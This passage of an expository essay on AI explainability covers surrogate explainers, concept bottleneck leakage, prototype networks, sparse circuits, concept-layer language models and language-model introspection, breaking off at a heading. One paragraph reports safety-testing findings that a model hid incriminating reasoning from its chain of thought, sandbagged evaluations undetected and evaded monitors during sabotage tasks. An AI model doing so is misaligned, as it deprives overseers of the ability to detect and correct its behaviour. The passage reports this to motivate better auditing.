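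Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from psychology. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes in reply, rarely the complete cause. A rejected applicant wants to know how she differs from someone the bank approved, and a full account of the network's arithmetic would not help her.

This reply is persuasive for details that do not affect the answer to the question. It doesn't justify using the surrogate that leaves out the postcode, because the postcode is the answer for 1,000 applicants. The requirement in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* would rule out that surrogate for anyone who didn't know about the omission. But the requirement is hard to meet in practice, since people often turn to an explainer because they do not know what the model does.

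*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state the omission in advance. It treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of causal questions. The researcher specifies how often each question comes up, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors. The surrogate's error rate is 1% if the questions come from all the bank's applicants equally, but 100% if they come only from the well-qualified applicants with the unfavourable postcode, so whether the omission is acceptable depends on which questions people will ask.

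Evidence from medicine suggests that imperfect explanations can be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had saliency maps. Wang and Yin (2021) found that post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This second result is more direct evidence about understanding, because a map could improve someone's decisions even if it misdescribed the model.

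But in other studies that Hatherley and colleagues discuss, some explanations made people rely too heavily on automated advice, and in one they made the combined performance of people and AI worse. Explanations with no real content could also lead people to report about as much trust as genuine ones did. The benefits evidently depend on the method and the task, so each use needs its own test.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts a limited form of the defence. It holds that post-hoc methods can give people a general grasp of a model (which philosophers call objectual understanding) but not knowledge of why the model does what it does (explanatory understanding). This limit seems reasonable for a surrogate that only matches outputs, but too strict for an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of many interventions,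 because those predictions are evidence about why the model gives its outputs.

### When the target changes

The premise about new versions is the easiest to defend, because it claims only that an explainer may go wrong. Suppose the bank replaces its OR model with the AND model but keeps the old explanation, "either a job or a guarantor is enough". Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have both, 360 have neither and 40 have exactly one. The old explanation still gives the right output for the first two groups, but it is wrong about all 40 applicants affected by the change. Because it agrees with the new model 96% of the time, an automatic check that flags agreement below 95% would miss the error.

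Methods can also fail when researchers apply them to a different architecture. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions in three models by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random directions matched to each model's activations, the 95th percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be unusually high only in OLMo-3. The main cause is that one coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen's activations and 32% in Llama's, while no coordinate accounts for more than 1.4% in OLMo-3's. Rescaling the coordinates reduces the problem. These figures come from one research programme and compare different models, not successive versions of the same model.

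An old explainer sometimes still works on a new version of its target. Existing NLAs, for example, worked fairly well on lightly fine-tuned targets. But their users could know this only because someone had tested it, so an explainer needs at least a new calibration after each update to the target.

### Which problems come from being separate?

Only the premises about agreement and about new versions depend on the explainer being separate. Opacity and limited expressiveness come from complexity, so they affect self-explaining models too. A chatbot that explains its own answer is as opaque as any verbalizer, and its explanation leaves out nearly everything the network computed. Leblanc points out that even a transparent model doesn't reveal everything people want to know about it, such as which training examples influenced it most or how an attacker could fool it.

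A linear regression avoids the problem of new versions because its coefficients are both the model and the explanation, so the two change together. A chatbot avoids it only if its description of its behaviour changes when the behaviour does, which has to be tested by experiment. Using the same weights to answer and to explain doesn't guarantee this, since training can change how a model answers without changing how it describes its answers.

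### What makes a model self-explainable?

On the strictest view, a model explains itself only if the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. Rudin's interpretable models meet this standard. Camburu uses a looser one, describing self-explanatory networks as having a built-in module that generates explanations. The prediction may not depend on the explanations this module generates.

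Miller departs further from the strict view. In his example, a program sorts pictures of insects and spiders, and a user asks why it put a picture in one group instead of another. Miller doubts that the sorting algorithm itself is a good source for the answer. He suggests that the program keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation, which records events such as detecting eight legs. This model of self may be an approximation, and he recommends one even for decision trees.

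How well the argument against separate explainers applies to Miller's proposal depends on where the record comes from. If the step that detects legs also writes the entry "eight legs detected", the program ensures that the entry is accurate. If someone fits the second model to the program's past outputs, that model is an ordinary surrogate. Even an accurate record may not explain the result, because the program might detect eight legs but sort the picture by its background colour. Deleting the legs from the picture would test this.

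*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 papers on explanation in technical systems. It defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. If an external component does the explaining, the review counts that component as part of an extended system. Only 24 of the papers met this definition, and most of those concern autonomous traffic or smart environments such as homes.

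| System | Strict view | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree on its own | Self-explaining | Interpretable, but not self-explainable |
| Language model that gives reasons, then judges whether a web address is a scam | Self-explaining only if the judgement depends on the reasons | Self-explainable |
| Vehicle with an external component that explains its actions | Not self-explaining | Self-explainable |
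| Classifier with LIME scores | Not self-explaining | Not self-explainable, because a ranking of features is not an explanation |

The two standards differ on the decision tree because the strict one is about whether an explanation is true of the model, while Beyer and colleagues' is about whether a person receives a usable explanation. Beyer and colleagues therefore require the system to present reasons actively, and they do not accept a surrogate model as an explanation in itself. They also propose levels of self-explainability from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. No working system in the review exceeded this level. The higher levels add tailoring to the audience, interaction with the user and, at Level 5, answers about hypothetical situations. None of the level descriptions includes a test of whether the explanations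 are true, although answers about hypothetical situations could at least be checked.

Under the review's definition, a developer could make a language model self-explainable by packaging it with a verbalizer that turns activations into reasons for the model's actions. This would change neither the language model's weights nor the evidence that the verbalizer's statements are true. The strict view would still class the verbalizer as a separate explainer, and the problems of agreement and new versions would still apply to it. The argument against separate explainers therefore supports only models that are self-explaining in the strict sense.

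## Do networks built to explain their predictions avoid the problem?

Linear regression is self-explaining in the strict sense, but it is too simple for photographs or prose. Designers of self-explaining networks therefore usually keep a readable last step and use ordinary neural networks to compute its inputs. The prediction is then computed from the explanation, so the two are always consistent, but the numbers in the explanation may not match their labels.

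### Weighted sums of concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, replaced both parts of a linear regression with neural networks. One network, h, turns an input x into a short list of concept scores. The other, θ, gives each concept a weight that depends on the input. The prediction is

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

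For one photograph, the score for "bird" might come from three concepts:

| Concept | Score h | Weight θ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Wheels | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Blue background | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The total is 1.8. A researcher can remove a concept by setting its weight to zero, without blacking out part of the photograph. Judging by the table, doing this for wings lowers the score to 0.

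The formula alone guarantees very little. Any network F fits it if one concept always scores 1 and has the weight F(x). The explanation would then be "concept 1 contributed everything", which is exact but useless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty for weights that change quickly between similar inputs. With one concept and one input number, the product rule gives

f′ = θh′ + θ′h

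A model with a fixed weight would have only the first term, and the penalty is the size of the second. For the useless explanation, h = 1 and θ = F, so the penalty is |F′|, which is large wherever the network's output changes sharply with its input.

With several concepts, the penalty is the size of the sum h₁∇θ₁ + … + hₖ∇θₖ, where hᵢ is a concept's score and ∇θᵢ is the gradient of its weight with respect to the input. Changes in different weights can therefore cancel. If two concepts both score 1, one weight can rise as fast as the other falls without any penalty.

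The explanations were much more stable between similar inputs than those of LIME, SHAP and the other post-hoc methods tested. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% to 98.7%. On the COMPAS data, the model reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression.

If no expert has supplied the concepts, h learns its own. Training requires that a decoder can rebuild the input from the concept scores and that few concepts are active at once. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the learned concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network mistook a deer for a ship, and the concepts helped to explain the error, which apparently came from the blue background. But the labels people give these concepts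 can be wrong or too narrow for the same reasons as the labels for a sparse autoencoder's features, which researchers choose in much the same way.

Both h and θ are still opaque. The table gives wings a weight of 2 but doesn't show why the weight is 2 and not 0.5. θ calculates that weight, and it was the more complex of the two networks in every experiment. For the COMPAS data, h just copied the input, so θ did all the learning.

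### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose the concepts in advance. Each training example has a label for every concept and for the answer. Training uses one loss for errors in the concept scores and another for errors in the answer. The model computes its answer from the concept scores alone, so a user who notices a wrong score can correct it and recompute the answer.

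However, a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't mention, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a bank's model has the single concept "steady job", and its training data come from staff who approved applicants with steady jobs unless they had an unfavourable postcode. Half of the applicants with steady jobs have such a postcode. If c is the concept score and the last step computes the probability of approval as σ(50(c − 0.94)), the network could learn these values:

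| Applicant with a steady job | Concept score | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable postcode | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unfavourable postcode | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Both scores round to "yes", so the concept detector is perfectly accurate by the usual measure. The explanation for the rejected applicant correctly lists her steady job but doesn't show that the exact score also encodes her postcode.

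Training both parts together rewards leakage. If every applicant with a steady job had a score of 1, the last step could do no better than give them all a probability of 0.5, and the average prediction loss would be log 2, or 0.69. Leakage reduces the prediction loss to 0.13 and adds a concept loss of only 0.06.

Replacing the rejected applicant's 0.90 with the true value, 1, exposes the problem. Her probability of approval rises to 0.95, although nothing about her job has changed. Rounding all scores to 0 or 1 before the last step prevents this leak, but a network with many concepts could still pass on hidden information by giving a few of them the wrong score.

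Rounding also makes the model worse at predicting what the staff decided, because it no longer has the postcode. Gao and colleagues describe this trade-off in their survey of interpretable language models, noting that a strict bottleneck discards whatever the chosen concepts leave out, even if the task needs it. Some designs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which preserves more detail but leaves more room for leakage.

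CB-LLM, a language model with a side channel around its concepts, uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that channel. This makes the model less likely to bypass the concepts, but the concept scores can still carry unrelated information.

### Prototypes and ordinary image classifiers

Prototype networks explain a prediction by comparing the input with learned examples. ProtoPNet (2019) compares the encoded patches of an image with a set of prototypes, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. A user might learn that one patch resembles part of a woodpecker in a training photograph. But the network measures similarity between activations, so the user can't tell whether the patches match in shape, colour or something a person wouldn't notice.

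*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) formally defines self-explainable models in a way that covers such networks. Under this definition, a model encodes the input, compares the encoding with prototypes, and turns the similarities into an output through a simple step such as averaging. The paper then proves that an ordinary convolutional image classifier already meets this definition.

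The proof relies on the fact that two operations can be done in either order. An ordinary classifier averages the activations of all patches, then takes the dot product of that average with a list of weights for each class. Taking the dot product for each patch first and then averaging gives the same result. For example, if two patches have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2) and the weights are (2, 1), the average activation is (2, 1) and the class score is 5. The separate dot products are 2 and 8, and their average is also 5. The weights therefore count as a prototype, and the dot product counts as a similarity.

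These prototypes represent the data poorly. On three datasets, the average cosine between a class's weights and the encoded images of that class was only about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for class centres found with k-means clustering. The weights only have to separate a class from the others, so they don't have to point towards its typical members.

Replacing the classifier with several k-means centres per class lowered accuracy on photographs of birds from 79.1% to 78.6%. ProtoPNet reached 66.4% with the same base network, though Boubekki and Clemmensen ran this competing method themselves.

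Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently black boxes. The theorem is better evidence that the definition is too weak, since renaming an image classifier's weights "prototypes" does not make the classifier easier to understand. The definition restricts only the last steps of the computation and places no limit on the encoder, which performs nearly all of it.

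Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition would have the same weakness if it required only the formula and stable weights. An ordinary classifier meets both requirements, because its score is a sum of averaged activations multiplied by fixed weights. The definition excludes most such classifiers only because it also requires the concepts to be few and interpretable. A program can count the concepts, but judging whether they are interpretable requires evidence about what each one means.

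### Selecting part of the input

A selector avoids the problem of naming concepts by showing the user part of the original input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that a word selector reveals which words the model uses but not how it uses them, since the module that predicts from those words can be a complex network.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to select a sufficient reason, a set of input features that keeps the prediction the same when the other features change. For an applicant with both a steady job and a guarantor, the smallest sufficient reason under the bank's AND model contains both facts. Under the OR model, either fact is enough. Sufficient reasons therefore distinguish the two models, which had identical Shapley values.

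What counts as sufficient depends on how the other features may change. They might take fixed baseline values, random values, or any values within a small distance of the originals. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a finished network is NP-complete even with a fixed baseline, so no known method can do it quickly for every network. Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the network as follows:

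1. The network makes a prediction and gives every input feature a score between 0 and 1.
2. Features that score at least 0.5 keep their values, and the others change in one of the three ways above.
3. The altered input goes through the same network, and a penalty applies if the prediction differs from the first one.
4. A second penalty on the total of the scores encourages the network to select fewer features.

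The table compares this method, called sufficient subset training (SST), with post-hoc methods that search for sufficient reasons in ordinary networks. It gives results for ImageNet photographs and for SNLI, a task in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related. "Success" is the share of test cases in which the prediction stayed the same.

| Method | Share of photograph selected | Success on photographs | Seconds per photograph | Share of text selected | Success on text |
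|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 118.6 | 10% | 40.24% |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262.4 | 12.74% | 49.29% |
| Gradient search | 78.97% | 90.92% | 266.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SST | 0.46% | 80.88% | About 0.0001 | 39% | 95.88% |

SST was by far the fastest. On text, its selections were much more reliable but also longer. On photographs, two of the post-hoc methods had higher success rates, though they selected far more of the image. SST lowered the network's accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet and by less than 1% on text, and raised it slightly on handwritten digits. Training takes at least twice the usual computation.

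In the test on photographs, SST selected only 0.46% of the image, but each of the other pixels could change by at most 0.12, so the rest of the picture was still recognisable. The result therefore doesn't show that the selected pixels contain all the evidence for the image's class. On handwritten digits, SST selected 1.42% of the image under the same kind of test, but 23.69% when the other pixels were blanked out. The post-hoc methods also explained different networks from the one trained with SST, so the comparison doesn't show whether SST is a better explainer or produces networks that are easier to explain.

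SST doesn't meet the strict standard for self-explanation either. The network makes its prediction from the full input, and discarding the selection afterwards would not change that prediction. The selection and the prediction share hidden layers, and training encourages them to agree, but the selection can still be wrong. If the selection is defined against a fixed baseline, a user can check it with one extra run, by blanking out everything outside it and seeing whether the prediction changes.

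### An explanation beside the prediction

Without a test of this kind, an explanation may be unrelated to the prediction it accompanies. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) makes this criticism of two networks that classify lung nodules in medical scans. The networks predict whether a nodule is cancerous and also score visual attributes, such as how round or spiky it is. Clinicians had rated these attributes for the training data, and the networks' designers presented the predicted scores as an explanation of the diagnosis.

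The diagnosis and the attribute scores come from separate branches that share only the early layers. The diagnosis branch might use information about spikiness or something else. Elton notes that the designers gave no evidence that the two outputs were related and no weights showing how much each attribute mattered.

He proposes a test based on mutual information, the measure used earlier for probes. Let Lᵢ be one of the numbers in the last shared layer, D the diagnosis and Aⱼ one attribute. Their relatedness is

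R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ I(Lᵢ; D) × I(Lᵢ; Aⱼ)

An attribute gets a high score if the numbers that reveal most about it also reveal most about the diagnosis. But the test can be wrong in both directions, even with only two shared numbers that are each 0 or 1 equally often:

| Shared numbers | Diagnosis | Attribute | R | Does the diagnosis use the number behind the attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ and L₂ are always equal | Copies L₁ | Copies L₂ | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | No |
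| L₁ and L₂ are independent | 1 if L₁ and L₂ differ | Copies L₁ | 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0 | Yes |

In the first case, the two numbers always agree in the data, so either one is enough to predict both outputs. Yet changing L₂ alone would change the attribute but not the diagnosis. In the second case, neither number alone helps predict the diagnosis, although changing either one would reverse it.

Elton acknowledges in a footnote that the test doesn't measure how information flows through the network. The test can identify attributes worth investigating, but showing that the diagnosis uses them requires intervening on the shared layer.

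He also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores. If this model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using additional information. As with any surrogate, equal accuracy is much weaker evidence that the network uses only those scores.

Elton does not expect interpretable models to replace deep networks on complex data, so he wants networks to report their uncertainty and warn users about inputs unlike those in training. Such warnings could prevent some harmful decisions even if the explanations are unreliable.

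### Language models with readable circuits

Designs that work for images or tables are harder to apply to language models, which have no short list of relevant concepts. Gao and colleagues' survey finds that most interpretable designs for language have been tested only at small or moderate scale, and that there is no accepted way to measure how interpretable they are. Researchers often report sparsity or modularity instead, but a sparse network can still have features with several unrelated meanings.

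In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when the rest was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall.

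The circuit for closing a string has just 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. This suggests that the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, because the average falls as the list grows. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new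 failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than matching known behaviour.

However, the models do not explain themselves in words. Researchers interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this line of research but cites a forum post called *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The concern about faithfulness is reasonable, because a circuit that works while everything else is frozen may not be the only route the complete model uses. In the original experiments, removing the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which answers part of this concern.

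Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size reduces capability, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Preliminary work uses sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but a sparse model used this way is a separate explainer and needs the same checks as any other.

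### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the concept layer that the company inserts just before the model's output. The layer gives each concept a score aᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a learned direction vᵢ. The sum of these directions replaces the usual activation. If o_y is the list of output weights for the word y, concept i contributes

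aᵢ × (vᵢ · o_y)

to that word's score. A concept with a score of 0.8 and a dot product of 2.5 adds exactly 2. Setting the concept's score to zero removes this contribution, so users can suppress a concept without retraining the model.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the released model has about 33,000 concepts with human-readable names and 100,000 discovered during training. A residual carries whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to the output comes from concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

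The 84% includes the discovered concepts as well as the named ones. In the 2025 design, training encourages the discovered concepts to reproduce everything in the activation that the named concepts miss. A prediction can therefore pass through the concept layer without depending much on any concept people chose.

The labels are also imprecise about where a concept occurs. An automatic system labels whole passages, and training compares each label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

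P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here pₜ is the concept's score at token t. Two tokens that each score 0.5 give P = 0.75, as do two tokens that score 0.75 and 0, so the label can't determine which tokens express the concept. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text, but accurate detection doesn't rule out leakage, as the bank's "steady job" concept showed.

The cost in performance seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing budgets, and found a small gap that did not grow with scale. They also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size:

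| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | About 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six other models' average of 57.8. Madsen and colleagues describe it as ahead of models trained on comparable budgets, but in their own table LLaDA scored about 10 points higher with roughly the same compute as the two models that Steerling-8B beat. These comparisons also mix the effect of the concept layer with differences in training data. The paired models isolate that effect better, but all of these figures come from the developer, and none are for a model at the scale of the most capable ones.

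The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't cause its decisions. The design answers part of this objection, since changing a concept's score changes the output by a known amount. But an ordinary transformer computes the scores. The concept layer contains only 4% of the parameters, and its exact arithmetic doesn't explain how the rest of the model arrived at them.

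Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace concept scores back to words in the prompt. Training on masked text gives the method a baseline familiar to the model, but the resulting word scores can still hide interactions between words. The complete explanation is therefore exact for the last step and approximate for everything before it.

Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". A stricter test of its named concepts would remove both the residual and the discovered concepts, then measure how much performance remained.

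## Can a language model describe its own processing better than another model can?

Developers have to build a concept layer into a model, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation might draw on information about the model that an outside explainer would have to guess. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can describe itself better than another model can with the same evidence.

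### Asking an untrained model

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: the answer is B". A model answers B, but without the hint it would have answered C. A faithful explanation of its answer would mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. As Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, models often failed to mention hints that had decided their answers. (Belinda Li is not the Li who led the PersonaQA experiments.)

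Belinda Li's group also asked an untrained Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without the hint. The model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although roughly half of the answers changed. In those cases, it named the right new answer 10.3% of the time.

Questions about numbers allow a more precise test. In an example from Mayne, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk. If the prediction switches at 110, then "110" is the only answer that is both valid and minimal. The answer "80" is also valid but gives little information about the threshold. The answer "130" is a smaller change, but it is false because the model would still predict high risk.

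*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on three small tables of realistic data. The researchers first collected each model's prediction for every row to find where its predictions switched. They then asked the models for changes that would reverse a prediction. The proposed changes almost always worked but were often much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually proposed one too small to reverse the prediction.

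The models' written reasoning showed no attempt to predict how they would respond to the altered case, and telling them to do so hardly helped. A user could do better by running the model on different values. If the prediction switches once between 80 and 135, repeatedly halving the range finds the switch in about six runs.

Self-explanations can be useful despite these results. They help predict model behaviour, according to the title of a 2026 paper that also has Mayne as first author. "Lower blood pressure would reduce the risk" is helpful even from a model that can't give the right number. The experiments did not test whether another model would have found the boundary more accurately.

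A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach that answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Developers therefore read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this has become harder, because Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

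These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code. Even so, the results show that a more capable model can be worse at revealing its reasoning, or at least better at withholding it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

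### When does a self-report need inside knowledge?

An accurate self-report doesn't necessarily come from privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not accept a language model's description of the process behind its "creative" writing as introspection. They do see a minimal case of introspection in an example where a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words.

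But if the model inferred its temperature from how erratic its own text was, another model could make the same inference from the same text. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter criterion, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), an early paper on this question, defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that do not follow from its training data. In its experiments, models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as how they would answer a given question, did so better than other models that had the same information about that behaviour. The models predicting themselves struggled with questions about long outputs, such as stories, and their training did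 not improve related abilities such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Predicting one's own answers may not require much self-knowledge. A person asked "What would you say if I asked you for the capital of Peru?" can think of Lima and report it. She can predict her answer better than someone who doesn't know whether she knows the capital, but she has learned nothing about how her memory works. A language model can likewise work through the hypothetical question and report the result. This is privileged access, but only to the model's outputs.

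### Training models on the results of experiments

Belinda Li's group tested whether language models can also learn to describe what happens inside them. They used existing interpretability tools to produce correct answers to three kinds of question, then fine-tuned models to give those answers.

| Question to the explainer | How the researchers obtained the answer |
|---|---|
| What kinds of input activate this direction? | From the published label of an SAE feature |
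| How would the output change if this activation replaced the one at a given place? | By replacing the activation and running the target |
| How would the answer change without the hint? | By removing the hint and running the target |

For the question about activation patching (replacing activations), the target might be given "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers take activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", average them over a block of layers, and insert the average at one token in the first run. The output may change from "France" to "Italy" or stay the same. The explainer is given the text, the inserted vector and its location, and must predict whether the output changes and what it will be.

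Training minimises the average −log p(E | q), where q is the question and E is the answer the tool produced. This is ordinary language model training on the correct answer, with any activation inserted in place of a word. If the explainer and the target have activations of different lengths, training also fits a linear map between the two sets of activations.

The table gives the share of completely correct answers for each combination of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the two tasks that involve running the target.

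| Task | Target | Qwen as explainer | Llama as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing the hint | Llama | 56.7% | 63.8% |
| Activation patching | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama | 41.7% | 48.6% |

Each of the two models explains itself better than the other model explains it, by about 7 to 25 percentage points. Because this holds for both models, the advantage can't come from one of them simply being the better explainer.

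An untrained Qwen scored 8.9% on the hint-removal task and 5.0% on the patching task. The 8.9% looks too low. The researchers report that the untrained model nearly always predicted no change, and that it named the right answer in 96.4% of the cases where nothing changed. If nothing changed in about half of the cases, the model should have been completely right about 40% of the time. The gain from training may therefore be smaller than it appears, but this does not affect the comparison between trained explainers.

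Simulation can also help with the hint task. The fine-tuned Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Predicting whether Qwen will follow the hint requires more than knowing its ordinary answers, but a large part of the score depends on them.

The result also doesn't easily meet Song and colleagues' criterion. Asking the explainer takes one run of a model of Qwen's size, and so does deleting the hint and asking the original Qwen again. This second method is always right, apart from any randomness in word choice. A self-explanation would be more valuable for a question that takes many runs to settle.

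For activation patching, Belinda Li and colleagues checked which parts of the question the explainers used. When Qwen explained itself, it scored 64.0% with the inserted activation and 59.9% when trained without it. Both scores are higher than the 54.1% Llama scored at explaining Qwen with the activation. When Llama explained itself, removing the activation lowered its score from 48.6% to 45.2%, which was still above Qwen's score at explaining Llama. So most of the self-explainer's advantage on this task does not depend on reading the activation. Much of it probably comes from knowing what the target tends to answer, as in the hint task.

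### Itself, or a model with similar activations?

The feature task gives better evidence about how well explainers read activations, because the question contains little besides the activation. The explainers had to describe 1,550 SAE features from the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they had not seen in training. They also had to describe complete activations from ordinary text, which contain many features at once.

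A language model scored how closely each description of a feature matched the feature's published label, shown here out of 100. For complete activations, the score is the result of the correlation test that researchers use for SAE labels, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | SAE features | Complete activations | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
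| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | No model |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, described Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B described itself, within the noise on these two measures. The experiment therefore found no privileged access, if that means an advantage that only the model itself has.

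The two results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest a different explanation, that understanding a vector depends a great deal on whether the explainer receives it in a form it can use. The explainer is the same in both rows, but in one the researchers fitted the map between the two models' activations before training began, which raised the score for complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen, whose activations have almost nothing in common with Llama's, did worse on complete activations than a baseline that copies the label of the nearest training feature.

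A model's ability to describe features can matter more than whether the features are its own. In a test on the features of the original Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1 at describing them, the original model scored 43.5, and Llama scored 34.5.

Similar activations are still useful in practice. With only 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% and 80% of its final scores on two measures of SAE descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% and 24%. A developer who has only a few thousand labels would therefore do better to start from the target model or a closely related one, even if the advantage doesn't come from self-knowledge.

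One could also object that, strictly speaking, none of this is self-explanation, because fine-tuning changes the explainer's weights while the target stays fixed, so the two end up as different models. Belinda Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use "self-explaining" in a looser sense. Their explainer is the fine-tuned copy from the opening table of explainers, and its descriptions may be wrong about the copy's own behaviour.

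### Explaining the model that training has changed

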